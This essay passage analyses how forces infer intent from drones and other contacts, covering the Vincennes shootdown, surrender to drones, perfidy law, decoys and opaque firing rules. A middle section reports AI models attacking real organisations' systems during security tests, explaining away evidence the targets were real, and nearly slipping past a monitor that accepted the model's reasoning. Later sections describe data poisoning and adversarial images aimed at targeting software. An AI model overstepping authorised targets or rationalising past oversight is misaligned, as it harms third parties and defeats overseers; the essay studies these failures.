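where β expresses how economical the observer expects the other party to be. Suppose a drone's path so far is the shortest way to hit the boat but two minutes longer than it needed to be for taking a photograph. If β is 0.2 per minute, the path is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely under attack, which gives the 7 percent above. If β is 1, the ratio is 7.4 and the probability of an attack is 28 percent. The flight is the same in both cases. A has only changed its assumption about how carefully B's drones save fuel, and B keeps that secret.

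The assumption fails for a drone with a fault, which may fly a path that serves no goal. It is also unreliable when the other party knows that somebody is watching. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes "keyhole" recognition, where the observed party is unaware of the observer, from "intended" recognition, where it is aware. B knows that A is watching and can take a detour to make an attack look like an inspection.

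Speed is a smaller problem here than in many other uses. Running a planner for every goal is too slow when an observer must infer intentions quickly, so engineers compute the costs in advance and store them. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) notes that such storage is hard in general but trivial for navigation, and a drone crossing open water poses mostly a navigation problem. Better computers would not help A much, because the drone has not yet taken the action that would reveal its intent.

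### The best evidence comes last

Suppose the drone flies at 50 metres a second, A's radar picks it up at 6 kilometres, and it starts its dive 250 metres out. It will reach the boat two minutes after detection. The probability is around 7 percent for most of the first 115 seconds, then jumps to 80 percent when A has five seconds left.

An interceptor drone needs more than five seconds to launch and reach its target, so A would have to send it while the evidence is still weak. Firing at a 7 percent probability of attack makes sense, by the threshold formula, only if losing the boat is about 13 times as bad as a wrong shot. In the table, that policy would destroy 5,700 harmless drones to stop 450 attackers.

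Suppose instead that A waits for the dive and relies on a gun that stops only half the attackers. It would shoot down 114 harmless drones and lose 225 boats. Even with interceptors that never miss, firing early is better only if losing a boat is at least about 25 times as bad as a wrong shot. That is unlikely for a cheap uncrewed boat and quite likely for a ship with a large crew. A good short-range gun may therefore prevent more mistaken shots than a better algorithm, because it lets A wait until it knows more.

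A can also try to get evidence sooner. If the patrol boat turns sharply, an attacker has to turn after it, while a drone with a navigation fault will probably carry on. This helps distinguish attackers from strays, but not from inspectors, which will also follow the boat to keep it in view. Radio warnings can help too, if the other side hears them and understands that they are meant for it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

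On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how the crew still came to believe an F-14 fighter was attacking them.

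The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew had good reasons to expect aircraft to join in. Iranian jets had flown during a similar clash in April, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after hearing of a possible threat.

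An operator then saw a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s, although the Airbus was transmitting only a civilian code. The operator had left the IFF equipment trained on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was late, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

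After that, the crew took ambiguous signs as hostile. The Airbus was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. It did not answer repeated warnings. Some were addressed to an Iranian fighter on a military frequency. Others went to an "unidentified aircraft" on the civilian distress frequency, and the investigators thought the pilots, busy with their climb and air traffic control, were probably not listening. An airliner was about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, so the silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

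The most puzzling error was that the captain heard reports of the Airbus descending, as an attacker might, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. The plane had climbed steadily to above 12,000 feet, and the ship's computers showed it climbing. After consulting Navy doctors who study combat stress, the investigators concluded that a key crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

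*The Vicennes incident* examines a more mundane explanation, that the crew may have read another aircraft's data. The ships' shared network first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed this to 4131. A British ship's report soon attached 4474 to a different aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then called up 4474 would have got that aircraft's data, and the official timeline shows that one operator did so for five seconds. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew is less likely to check a wrong reading that fits what they expect.

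Bayes' rule shows how much a misread sign can matter. Suppose the gunfight had made an attack as likely as not, and that a descent is ten times as likely in an attack as on a normal flight, while a climb is one-tenth as likely. Misreading the climb as a descent would then have raised the probability of an attack from 50 percent to 91 percent, when a correct reading would have lowered it to 9 percent.

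The frigate USS Sides was following the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, past behaviour and the absence of radar signals. The captain of the Vincennes also knew about the missing radar signals, but reasoned that an F-14 can attack with its radar off. Comparing the two captains is a little unfair, since the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

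The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in his endorsement that the crew's errors probably did not decide the outcome, because even without the F-14 report the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it as a threat. That label came from standing orders for aircraft leaving the Iranian coast, so it reflected an assumption made before the contact appeared. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. Their finding is decent evidence for showing commanders raw altitude and speed, but much weaker evidence for letting software judge intentions, which the ship's system did not attempt.

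### When the contact has no crew

The crew of the Vincennes was at least trying to judge what other people intended. An unsure pilot may slow down, circle or ask a question on the radio, and other crews can notice the hesitation. They can also usually assume that a pilot wants to live. Rivals who have watched each other for years know how the other side trains its crews and tends to act in a crisis.

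A drone gives much less evidence of intent. Its software may compare two options, but it does so in milliseconds and no outside observer can see it. B's published doctrine may contain little about how that software behaves. Risky behaviour is also weaker evidence of an attack when no pilot is at risk. In the table, 5 percent of the probes that fly straight at the boat go on to dive. If that share is 20 percent because B doesn't mind losing a few cheap drones, the probability that a diving drone is attacking falls from 80 percent to 57 percent.

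People readily assume intent where there is none, according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*. A navigation fault that takes a drone over A's territory can easily look like a provocation, particularly when tensions are already high.

The drone's flight may have any of several intentions behind it, or none. B's commander may have ordered it to approach the boat. The commander may instead have ordered a routine patrol, unaware that a programmer had written a rule that sends the drone toward any new radar signal. Or jamming may have corrupted the drone's position data, and nobody wanted it there. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia attack, a person chose the place and the drone selected the target, so the intention behind even a deliberate attack can be divided among several people and a program. The lines of responsibility between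 operators, regulators and designers also blur as systems become more complex, according to Just Security.

It helps A to separate the decision to shoot from the decision to retaliate. To decide whether to shoot, A needs to predict what the drone will do. A faulty drone with a live warhead that is about to hit a crewed ship is dangerous whatever B wanted, and A should shoot it down. To decide whether to retaliate, A needs to know whether B's government intended the attack or the drone malfunctioned. The phrase "hostile intent" covers both questions, which did little harm when every aircraft had a pilot. A fairly simple automatic rule can answer the first question. A government usually has hours or days to answer the second, so there is little reason to give it to a machine. Even with that time, governments may judge badly. Research that Just Security cites suggests that security experts in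 a crisis may forgive a human error more readily than one by an AI-directed system.

### Surrendering to a machine

Machines also have to infer people's intentions, and the hardest case is a soldier who wants to surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The circumstances must also make it feasible for the other side to accept the surrender.

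In 2022, Ukraine set up a procedure called "I Want to Live" for Russian soldiers to surrender to a small drone. The soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and waits for the drone. When it arrives, the soldier keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

Lawyers disagree about whether troops on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, since it cannot take them prisoner. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two US military law teachers, reject that view in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). They compare the drone's operator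 to a lone infantry soldier sent to meet prisoners and escort them back. In their view, the surrender takes effect when the surrendering soldier follows the operator's directions, even if the drone is unarmed.

By 2025, soldiers were surrendering to drones and robots without arranging it beforehand. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and explosive ground robots, and described the resulting surrender as the first of its kind (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*). After one robot exploded, the Russians made a cardboard sign (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian brigade captures Russian positions after drone-only assault leaves enemy defenseless*). The brigade says that another robot was already approaching their wrecked dugout when they gave up, and that small drones then led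 the survivors to Ukrainian lines (Gwara Media, *Ukrainian brigade conducts assault operation, takes Russian troops prisoner using only drones*).

A larger case followed in autumn 2026, when Kyiv says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation that included armed robots dropped more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. Kottasová and Vlasova could not verify the claim (*Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, 2026). Prisoners in the army's video describe eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed to the surrenders as much as the robots did.

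These cases show that surrender through a machine can work when a person is watching. In the hotline procedure an operator sees the raised hands, the robots in the 2026 operation had operators in distant command centres, and somebody evidently read the cardboard sign. The cases are little evidence of how surrender would work with an autonomous weapon that has lost its link to its operator. A modern AI model could very probably read the sign, but the small computer on a cheap drone may not be able to run such a model, and the drone's software also needs an instruction to break off when it detects a surrender sign. The software must also handle people who are too wounded to make a clear gesture, and a few who feign surrender.

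People everywhere understand raised hands, but a soldier surrendering to an autonomous weapon cannot know which signals its software recognises. The Ukrainian drone's up-and-down movement partly solves this problem by showing the soldier that the message was received. An autonomous weapon would need some equivalent, or people would not know whether it had recognised their surrender.

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that machines will fail to recognise surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends such weapons, discusses this objection. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if only a short time passes between launch and impact, because its targets have little chance to surrender in that time anyway. This justification weakens the longer a weapon searches by itself.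 It would apply to last-mile navigation in Ukraine, where the drone flies alone for perhaps a kilometre, but not to one of A's patrol boats after two days without a radio link.

### Machines judging machines

Machines have already fought each other. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the ground robots in this attack. People probably steered most of the machines on both sides. If they had been autonomous, each side's software would have had to predict the other's from old recordings, without a crew to watch or hear on the radio. An unusual manoeuvre might be an attack, a fault or a new software version, and neither program would have any common sense about the other to help it tell which.

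There is little public evidence on how military software infers a contact's intent. There is better evidence on the related question of how well current AI agents judge the situation they are in. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth case. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

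Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models said they believed. In the most serious case, it showed each piece of output that Claude Mythos 5 had received during the incident to separate copies of the model that had none of the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its steps. In the other steps, it explained the signs away as part of the simulation or ignored the question.

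Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point these signs raised the share of runs in which the model said the systems were real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but they did not significantly change its actions. A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing on its original route, although in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next step, and 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

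Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it understood that the systems were real, but it carried on in most replays. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5.

As on the Vincennes, an early belief about the situation shaped how later evidence was read, and contrary signs had little effect. But the models had been instructed to attack computers and lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Other AI models also did much of the grading, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A formula-based target selector like Scaleout's has no long chain of reasoning in which an early belief could distort later judgments, so the lesson applies mainly to forces that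 let language-model agents interpret a developing encounter over many steps.

For such systems, the 79 percent result suggests a simple precaution. A second copy of the model could assess each new piece of sensor data without seeing the first copy's earlier conclusions or reasoning. Hiding the reasoning matters because one of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident after accepting the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without the history, the second copy would not know the current base rate, so A would have to supply it separately.

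## Decoys, disguised units and false signals

A decoy makes something harmless look like a military target so that the enemy wastes ammunition on it, while a disguise makes a military unit look harmless so that the enemy lets it come close. Either can fool a machine. Firing at decoys leaves a side short of missiles, but losing ships to fake fishing boats gives it a reason to start firing at real ones. The law of war bans some disguises largely to prevent such attacks on real civilians.

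### What the law allows

Perfidy is the unlawful kind of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I defines it as inviting an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that confidence. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way. Its examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, and posing as personnel of the United Nations or a neutral state. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, accepts the ban on perfidious killing and wounding as customary law but disputes that the customary ban also covers capture.

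A ruse misleads the enemy or tempts him to act recklessly. It is lawful because it breaks no rule of the law of war and makes no false claim to protection. Article 37 gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Ukraine has used wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), Biggerstaff explains why these are lawful. A fake launcher is meant to draw fire, so it makes no claim to protection.

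A false flag, in the everyday sense, is the flag, insignia or uniform of a state other than one's own. Article 39 of Additional Protocol I bans using those of neutral states in an armed conflict. It also bans using the enemy's while attacking, or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". It does not change the older rules on spying and naval flags, including the custom that a warship may fly false colours until it opens fire. Article 38 separately bans misuse of the red cross and similar emblems, even when the misuse harms or deceives nobody.

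The Protocol also covers the side that is unsure what it is looking at. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. A fishing boat fits that description. Neither article sets a percentage of doubt below which the presumption no longer applies.

### Hard cases in the strait

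These rules apply only in armed conflict, so suppose A and B are already fighting. One of B's armed drones broadcasts an airliner's transponder code and then kills sailors on one of A's ships. A Harvard manual on air warfare treats it as perfidy for a military aircraft to feign civilian status, according to Just Security's analysis of a US strike on an alleged drug boat in September 2025. The aircraft used in that strike reportedly had no military markings. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former military lawyer, told Salon (2026) that the critical question was whether there was a credible reason for the missing markings other than exploiting a civilian appearance. It is hard to think of such a reason for broadcasting an airliner's code from an armed drone.

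B could reply that only A's software received the code, and software has no confidence to betray. According to Price (2020), the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to international law in cyber operations, disagreed about a similar case in which an attacker kills officers by hacking their pacemakers. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei reject B's argument in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes until the opponent's software holds fire, then releases drones that kill people. In their view, software relies on a signal whenever it holds fire because of that signal. If the law did not cover such deception, a force that programmed its weapons to spare ambulances would be easier to attack than one that did not. They call this the "compliance paradox".

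Their reading is better, because A's officers decided that the software should accept civilian codes as genuine, and B is exploiting that decision. The reading is harder to apply if the drone sends noise instead of a recognised code, and A's software happens to classify the noise as a civilian signal. That resembles ordinary electronic warfare, and proving that B designed the noise to feign protection might require access to B's software.

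B has a stronger defence if the drone sinks an uncrewed patrol boat, because Article 37 covers killing, injuring or capturing an adversary and nobody was aboard. According to a commentary quoted by Just Security, the article does not ban destroying property through perfidious deception. So as forces replace crews with machines, more of this deception may fall outside the ban, although it damages trust in civilian codes just as much. B would probably still break the rule that only military aircraft may carry out attacks in a war between states, since on the prevailing view an aircraft needs military markings to count as one.

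The law on the launcher on a fishing boat is clearest when B's sailors dress as fishermen and kill A's sailors. Salon reports that the United States charged a Guantánamo detainee over al-Qaeda's 2000 attack on a navy ship, in which the attackers acted friendly as they brought a hidden bomb alongside. Lawyers disagree about cases where only the object is disguised, such as an uncrewed boat built to look like a trawler.

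Rogier Bartels argues in Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy* that such killing is perfidy because the law protects civilian objects as well as civilians, and that attacking from a fake ambulance is clearly perfidious. Kevin Jon Heller replies in Just Security's *No, Disguising Military Equipment As Civilian Objects to Help Kill Isn’t Perfidy* that soldiers lawfully ambush enemies from behind parked cars, camouflage tanks in villages and, during combat, lay unmarked mines under city streets. These tactics all exploit the innocent appearance of civilian objects, and he knows of no state that considers throwing grenades from behind a parked car perfidy.

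Heller's examples are hard to rebut in the case of a bomb in a wrecked car. They apply less well to a moving fishing boat, because A's gunners would spare it mainly to protect the people they assume are aboard. If B disguises a vessel as a trawler, it therefore deceives them about the people aboard as well as the vessel. If B instead hides a launcher on a working boat with its crew aboard, it may be using civilians as shields, which Article 51 forbids. Under the same article, A keeps its duties toward civilians even when B breaks the rules.

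If B's robot rolls forward under a white flag and then explodes, B could argue that A's soldiers never owed the robot anything, because the duty to accept a surrender protects people. This argument works only if the soldiers thought the machine itself was surrendering. A white flag more naturally means that the people behind the robot want to surrender or talk. If soldiers leave cover to meet those people and the robot kills the soldiers, B has feigned surrender. It would be at least as bad for a drone to pretend to accept a soldier's surrender and then lead him into an ambush, and this would make procedures like Ukraine's "I Want to Live" useless.

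Finally, B's drone might answer A's IFF challenge with a copied code. This is not perfidy, because belonging to A's forces gives an aircraft no legal protection from B. The dispute is over whether a code counts as an enemy emblem under Article 39. The drafters had tangible objects in mind, and a code is arguably more like a stolen password, but it now serves much of the purpose that painted markings once did. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese discuss the equivalent question for computer networks in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). They also describe a narrow view, on which the ban covers only the use of enemy indicators in support of an attack, and a broader one, on which it also covers their use to shield or favour any military operation. On the broader view, even a camera drone with a copied code could break the rule.

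### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. Ukrainian intelligence says it used 117 drones and damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Yamada (2025), a Japanese air force officer, notes in *スパイダーウェブ作戦の衝撃* that analysts who studied video and satellite images could confirm only about 12.

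The Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) describes how Ukraine used hidden drones to attack Russian bases. Ukraine's security service smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in the roofs of wooden cabins that looked like ordinary cargo. Russian drivers who reportedly did not know what they were carrying trucked the cabins to petrol stations and lay-bys near the bases. Ukrainian operators opened the cabins remotely and steered the drones over Russia's civilian mobile network. When some drones lost the signal, software flew them along planned routes. The trucks then exploded, apparently to keep the method secret.

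Military aircraft are lawful targets, so the legal argument is about the trucks. The article argues that the law of war tolerates the military use of civilian objects. Soldiers may drive off in a van they find with the keys inside, for example, and the van then becomes a lawful target. The ban on perfidy also hardly applies to an attack aimed at aircraft, if the ban does not cover property. Bartels, by contrast, holds that the cabins invited Russian guards to trust a civilian truck, and that using them to kill airmen would be perfidy. Ukraine's case is weakest on the drivers, who were civilians and did not know that Ukraine had placed them next to hidden weapons. The article notes that this may raise a question under the rule against human shields.

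Based on the public facts, the attack on the aircraft was probably lawful. But it gave guards at Russian air bases a reason to fear ordinary trucks, which puts drivers who stop near those bases at greater risk.

### Why marks lose their value

Game theorists call this a signalling problem. A mark, such as a fishing flag or a civilian transponder code, is informative only while impostors would lose more than they gain by copying it. Suppose any boat in the strait gains 10 units by being taken for a fishing boat. If a real fishing crew loses 1 unit by showing the mark and an impostor loses 20, only the fishing crew will show it. If the impostor's loss falls to 2, both will. Neither can then gain by dropping the mark, since an unmarked boat would look more suspicious. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types send the same signal, so the mark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and A learns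 nothing from it.

A painted red cross is easy to copy. It protects medics only if soldiers are disciplined, fear punishment and want their own medics spared, and all of these conditions can collapse quickly. Watts warns in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that even one perfidious act can permanently end the possibility of humanitarian exchange between enemies. Bartels quotes Watts's example from Iraq. After opponents had repeatedly hidden bombs in civilian cars and other civilian objects, a US aviation commander described routinely attacking planters, rubbish piles and vehicles outside homes.

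If even a small share of the apparent fishing boats in the strait are disguised launchers, A may fire on all of them. Suppose a disguised launcher could hit a crowded troopship, and A regards missing one as 50 times as bad as wrongly sinking a fishing boat. Under the threshold formula, A fires when the probability that a boat is a launcher exceeds 1/(1 + 50), or about 2 percent. Suppose also that 1,000 boats cross and A cannot tell them apart. The table counts each wrongful sinking as a loss of 1 and each missed launcher as a loss of 50.

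| Disguised launchers | Real fishing boats | Cost of sparing every boat | Cost of sinking every boat | Cheaper for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 990 | 500 | 990 | Spare them |
| 20 (2%) | 980 | 1,000 | 980 | Sink them |
| 30 (3%) | 970 | 1,500 | 970 | Sink them |

A would spare the fishing boats if 1 percent of them were disguised launchers, but it would target every boat if 3 percent were. In a fleet of 1,000, it would sink 970 innocent boats to stop 30 launchers.

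This calculation shows A's incentive, not what the law permits. The presumption of civilian status protects boats like these, each of which is 97 percent likely to be civilian. Sinking all 1,000 would be an indiscriminate attack, however much A values its troopship. The danger is that someone programs a patrol boat to weigh the losses this way without noticing that, at a base rate of 3 percent, it would sink every boat.

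A would also struggle to tell which row of the table applied. If it searched 100 boats at random, the chance of finding exactly two launchers would be about 18 percent if 1 percent of all boats were disguised, and about 23 percent if 3 percent were. A could therefore infer almost nothing from finding two about whether the share was above or below the threshold.

If B wants to sink ships, it should keep the share of disguised boats just under 2 percent, because above that level A fires at everyone and the disguise stops working. If B wants the world to see A killing fishermen, it has an incentive to exceed 2 percent.

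A would do better to stop and search boats, or keep them away from the troopship, than to spare or sink them all. With the 90 percent threshold worked out earlier, an uncrewed patrol boat guarding only itself would spare the fishermen in every row of the table.

A mark that is hard to copy would also help, if the rivals could agree on one. Suppose 3 percent of boats are launchers, every fishing boat carries the mark and only one launcher in ten can copy it. The probability that a marked boat is a launcher would be about 0.3 percent. But a fishing boat whose mark failed would be in more danger than before.

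### Deceiving a machine

A decoy meant to fool people has to look right, while one meant to fool a machine has to produce the right sensor readings, such as a vehicle's heat or radar echo, and may look unconvincing to a person standing next to it. According to Biggerstaff, Ukraine's wooden HIMARS were nearly indistinguishable from real ones when Russian drones spotted them, and Russian warships fired cruise missiles at them. People were probably judging the drone images, so the case shows that cheap decoys work against remote sensors, but not that they fool target-recognition software.

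Software can also fail in ways that people don't. Small changes to an image can make a program mislabel an object. A human supervisor may not notice these changes, so adding a person to the process will not necessarily catch the error. A person is more likely to catch it when the program mislabels a crude object that happens to match what it learned.

In data poisoning, the opponent plants false examples in the data from which a program learns, or feeds false reports into the systems that supply it. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese military trains its forces to poison data, to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to swamp computers with noise. The military also trains its people to notice when their own machines are wrong. This training is evidence that China takes the problem seriously,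 but one can learn little from it about how well the methods work in combat.

Deception aimed at machines is also easier to repeat, because patrol boats with identical software tend to make the same mistakes. White and his co-authors point out that an opponent can probe and map a system that applies a rule reliably. Combining different kinds of sensor helps, because a decoy then has to fool all of them at once.

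A machine might learn to use an illegal disguise by itself. Kwik and Wiese describe a hypothetical program that defends a military network and learns by trial and error which actions reduce attacks. It could find that attackers tend to leave the Red Cross alone and start presenting its own network as a Red Cross one. Perfidy requires intent, but the ban on misusing the red cross does not, so the program's owner could break the law without knowing it. This legal point matters for any system that learns. Kwik and Wiese suggest using human-supervised training to limit which identities the program may imitate.

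Deception can also draw enemy fire toward civilians. Suppose A makes B's sensors falsely detect a warship in a bay full of fishing boats, and B attacks the bay. Gary Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, examines who is responsible. Under the Oslo Manual, another expert guide to the law of war, anyone who seizes control of an enemy weapon is responsible for its use while in control. Misleading the enemy is different, since B still chose to fire. Corn worries that blaming the deceiver could excuse the attacker from checking its targets. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over several inhabited parts of Normandy, and the law on endangering residents in this way is still unsettled. At the least, A can foresee who is in the bay, and it could place the false warship in empty water instead.

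### Hiding versus finding

Some strategists expect sensors to make such deception futile. Corn quotes Christian Brose of the arms company Anduril, who predicted that hiding would become "far more difficult, if not impossible". On this view, a commander with enough satellites, drones and software to interpret their data would see everything that matters.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue nearly the opposite. They expect AI to produce "fog of war machines", automated planners that combine decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment to confuse an enemy. The hider starts with an advantage because it has complete data on its own forces and can model how they look to a sensor, while the finder has to work from noisy and partly false data. One way to build the fakes is to train one program to generate imitation sensor readings and another to tell them from real ones,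 using the results to improve both.

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that makes a commander more certain of something false from deception that makes a commander less certain of everything. Geist and Blumenthal think machines could be good at creating this uncertainty by arranging objects and signals in ways that neither software nor human analysts can make sense of.

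Geist developed the idea further with six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Their January report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger et al., 2026), analyses hiding versus finding as one of the four contests. They recommend that the US military use AI in ways that exploit deception, large numbers of weapons, local initiative and resilience to hacking. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, their automated planner would move troops while satellites are out of view and sometimes reveal real units on purpose.

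Part of the argument in the RAND analysis is about the difficulty of tracking many objects with many sensors. Software has to work out which detections come from the same object. If three sensors each see the same ten boats, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match their detections. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. More computing power is of limited help because each extra boat multiplies the number of possible matches. According to the same analysis, even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

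The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases. Ten boats a kilometre apart are easy to match, and a finder can often manage with an approximate answer. Geist and Blumenthal accept that existing methods work fairly well when there is little clutter, but say they quickly get worse as clutter increases. The hider therefore benefits from NP-hardness only if it can create enough clutter, which depends on how cheaply it can make convincing decoys.

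Ryan and Singer report that deception has become harder in Ukraine because military and commercial sensors now guide large numbers of precision weapons. But they also describe an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The speakers played recorded voices to suggest that soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots then attacked at a place the Russians did not expect, and the Ukrainians took the trench.

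Spiderweb is the most useful test because sensing both succeeded and failed in the same operation. Ukraine prepared it for 18 months, and the trucks reportedly passed through Russian security controls unnoticed, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies European security. But outside analysts could count the aircraft hit from satellite images, and their total was far below Kyiv's. The drones were harder to detect because they were inside trucks that looked like thousands of others, while bombers are large, few and hard to hide on an airfield.

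This evidence is skewed toward successful tricks because they attract attention, and nobody has published a count of the decoys that Russian crews ignored. Ryan and Singer found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the war's lessons examine deception at all. Still, it seems possible to hide anything small enough to fit inside an ordinary civilian object, contrary to the claim that there will be nowhere to hide. A's sensors may well detect every boat in the strait, but A won't know from that which ones carry launchers.

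Better deception also makes it harder for rivals to reassure each other. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which even sincere attempts at openness fail because the other side suspects they are staged. If B showed A's inspectors a harmless camera drone, A still could not be sure that the drones in the strait were the same.

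## Secret decision rules in a rival's machines

Even if A's sensors identified every drone belonging to its rival B and showed which ones carried warheads, A would not know when those drones would fire, because that depends on software it cannot see. B may deliberately keep the decision rules secret. The software may also be opaque, meaning that even B's own engineers cannot fully explain or predict its decisions. If A does work out the rules, an update can change them.

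A rival that decides to talk can end the secrecy about its machines' decision rules, but it may still be unable to say reliably what the machines will do. If an admiral asks a rival admiral whether a drone will fire, an honest "no" may still be wrong when the software is opaque even to the side that operates it. Even if the answer is correct, it can be relied on only until the next software update.

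### What A's planners cannot see

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives several reasons why software can be opaque even to its owner. Large trained networks have too many connections for anyone to check them all. Developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before reviewers have finished with the previous version. Some systems can rewrite their own program while operating, so nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running.

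| What A wants to know | Secrecy | Opacity | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure a drone must be before it fires | B classifies the number | B knows the number but not which sights will push the drone's score above it | B lowers the number overnight |
| What a drone does when A warns it | B does not publish the response | Nobody knows how the drone will classify A's flares | A flare that turned drones back in May draws fire in June |
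| Whether a person can stop it | Drones with and without an operator look alike | The operator has a screen but cannot tell why the drone is turning | B drops the need for approval |

A can learn something by watching B's drones. If A's boats pass close to them 30 times and draw no fire, the 3/*n* rule for error-free trials gives 95 percent confidence that the drones fire on fewer than about 10 percent of such passes. A can infer little from this about other kinds of encounter, and it has to restart the count whenever B updates the drones.

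Whether a person controls B's drones may depend on what A does. Suppose the drones ask an operator for approval while they have a radio link and decide alone when they lose it. If A jams radio links in the strait to make the drones less dangerous, it also cuts off the only person who could call off an attack.

### Why states hide the rules

An opponent who knows a firing rule can work around it. If B's drones attack anything within 1,000 metres, A's boats can wait indefinitely at 1,001 metres. If the drones fire only at 90 percent certainty, A can disguise its boats well enough to keep that certainty at 85 percent. B could also exploit A's rules by keeping the share of fishing boats that are disguised military units just below the level at which A starts sinking all fishing boats.

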